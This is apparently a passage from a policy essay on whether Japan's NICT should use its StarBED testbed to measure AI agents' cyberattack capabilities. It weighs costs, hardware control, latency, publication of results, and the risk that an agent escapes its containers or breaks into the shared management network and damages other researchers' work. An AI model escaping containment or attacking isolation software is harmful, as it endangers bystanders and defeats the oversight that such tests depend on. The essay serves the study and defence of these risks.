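Japan might also want a national host so that it does not depend on foreign companies to learn what AI attackers can do. NICT lists "technological autonomy" in critical digital infrastructure among the aims behind its new five-year plan. Owning the network doesn't give NICT access to developers' models, though. If a developer refused to take part, NICT could test only open models, which are some months behind. Those models would still be worth testing, because anyone can download them and no company can switch them off.

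### The case against

A team could rent the machines from a cloud company instead. Many range operators already do this: *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (Ukwandu, Ben Farah and colleagues, 2020) lists 17 ranges as cloud deployments and gives no deployment details for the others. If a 4 GB virtual machine cost $0.06 an hour, 1,500 of them would cost $90 an hour, or about $3,800 for 42.6 hours. Fifty successful attempts at GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 would cost about $21,000 in tokens. Even if the cloud price were twice as high, the machines would cost much less than the tokens, so free servers would not be much of a reason to choose StarBED.

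Control of the hardware is a better reason to use StarBED. The team can give each range a whole server, connect unusual equipment and arrange with NICT how to disconnect everything. Some clouds also rent out whole servers, so the advantage is largest for experiments with real devices or with agents that may attack the isolation software.

StarBED's distance from the model matters less. If an attack involves 5,000 commands and each takes an extra 0.2 seconds to travel to StarBED and back, the total delay is less than 17 minutes in an attack that lasts 42 hours.

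Some experiments do not need a large host. Bitzki and colleagues ran their testbed, which includes 60 attack scenarios, on ordinary PCs, one with only 16 GB of memory. It can show how a particular service behaves under attack, but they did not set out to reproduce a whole company's network. They also excluded attackers who escape from the containers that hold the software, and such escapes are one of the main dangers with a capable AI agent. A team could develop its attack tests on a PC and move to StarBED only when it needed to reproduce complete offices.

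The risk to StarBED's other users is a more serious objection. An agent that got into the management network could damage their research. Separate nodes and VLANs reduce the risk, but the switches and management servers are still shared. NICT could require a break-out test first or run the strongest models only when no other group was using the testbed. Closing it to other groups for two weeks would strain NICT's relations with them, so exclusive use would make sense for an occasional large experiment but not for weekly tests.

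NICT may have other priorities, since its testbed plans centre on mobile and optical networks. But cybersecurity is also one of its strategic fields, so the subject alone should not rule the experiment out. Someone at NICT would still have to want the experiment enough to pay for its preparation and supervision.

Finally, publishing the results could help attackers. If a model reached an imitation hospital's records in nine of ten attempts, reporting that would warn hospitals, but publishing the commands it used could help someone repeat the attack on a real one. NICT could publish the success rates, the general design of the network and the stage at which each attempt failed, while keeping the exploits and full logs private. Other researchers would then find it harder to check the findings, so NICT could let a few of them inspect the logs on its premises. If an agent found a previously unknown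 flaw in real software, NICT should tell the maker and wait for a fix before publishing anything that would reveal the flaw.
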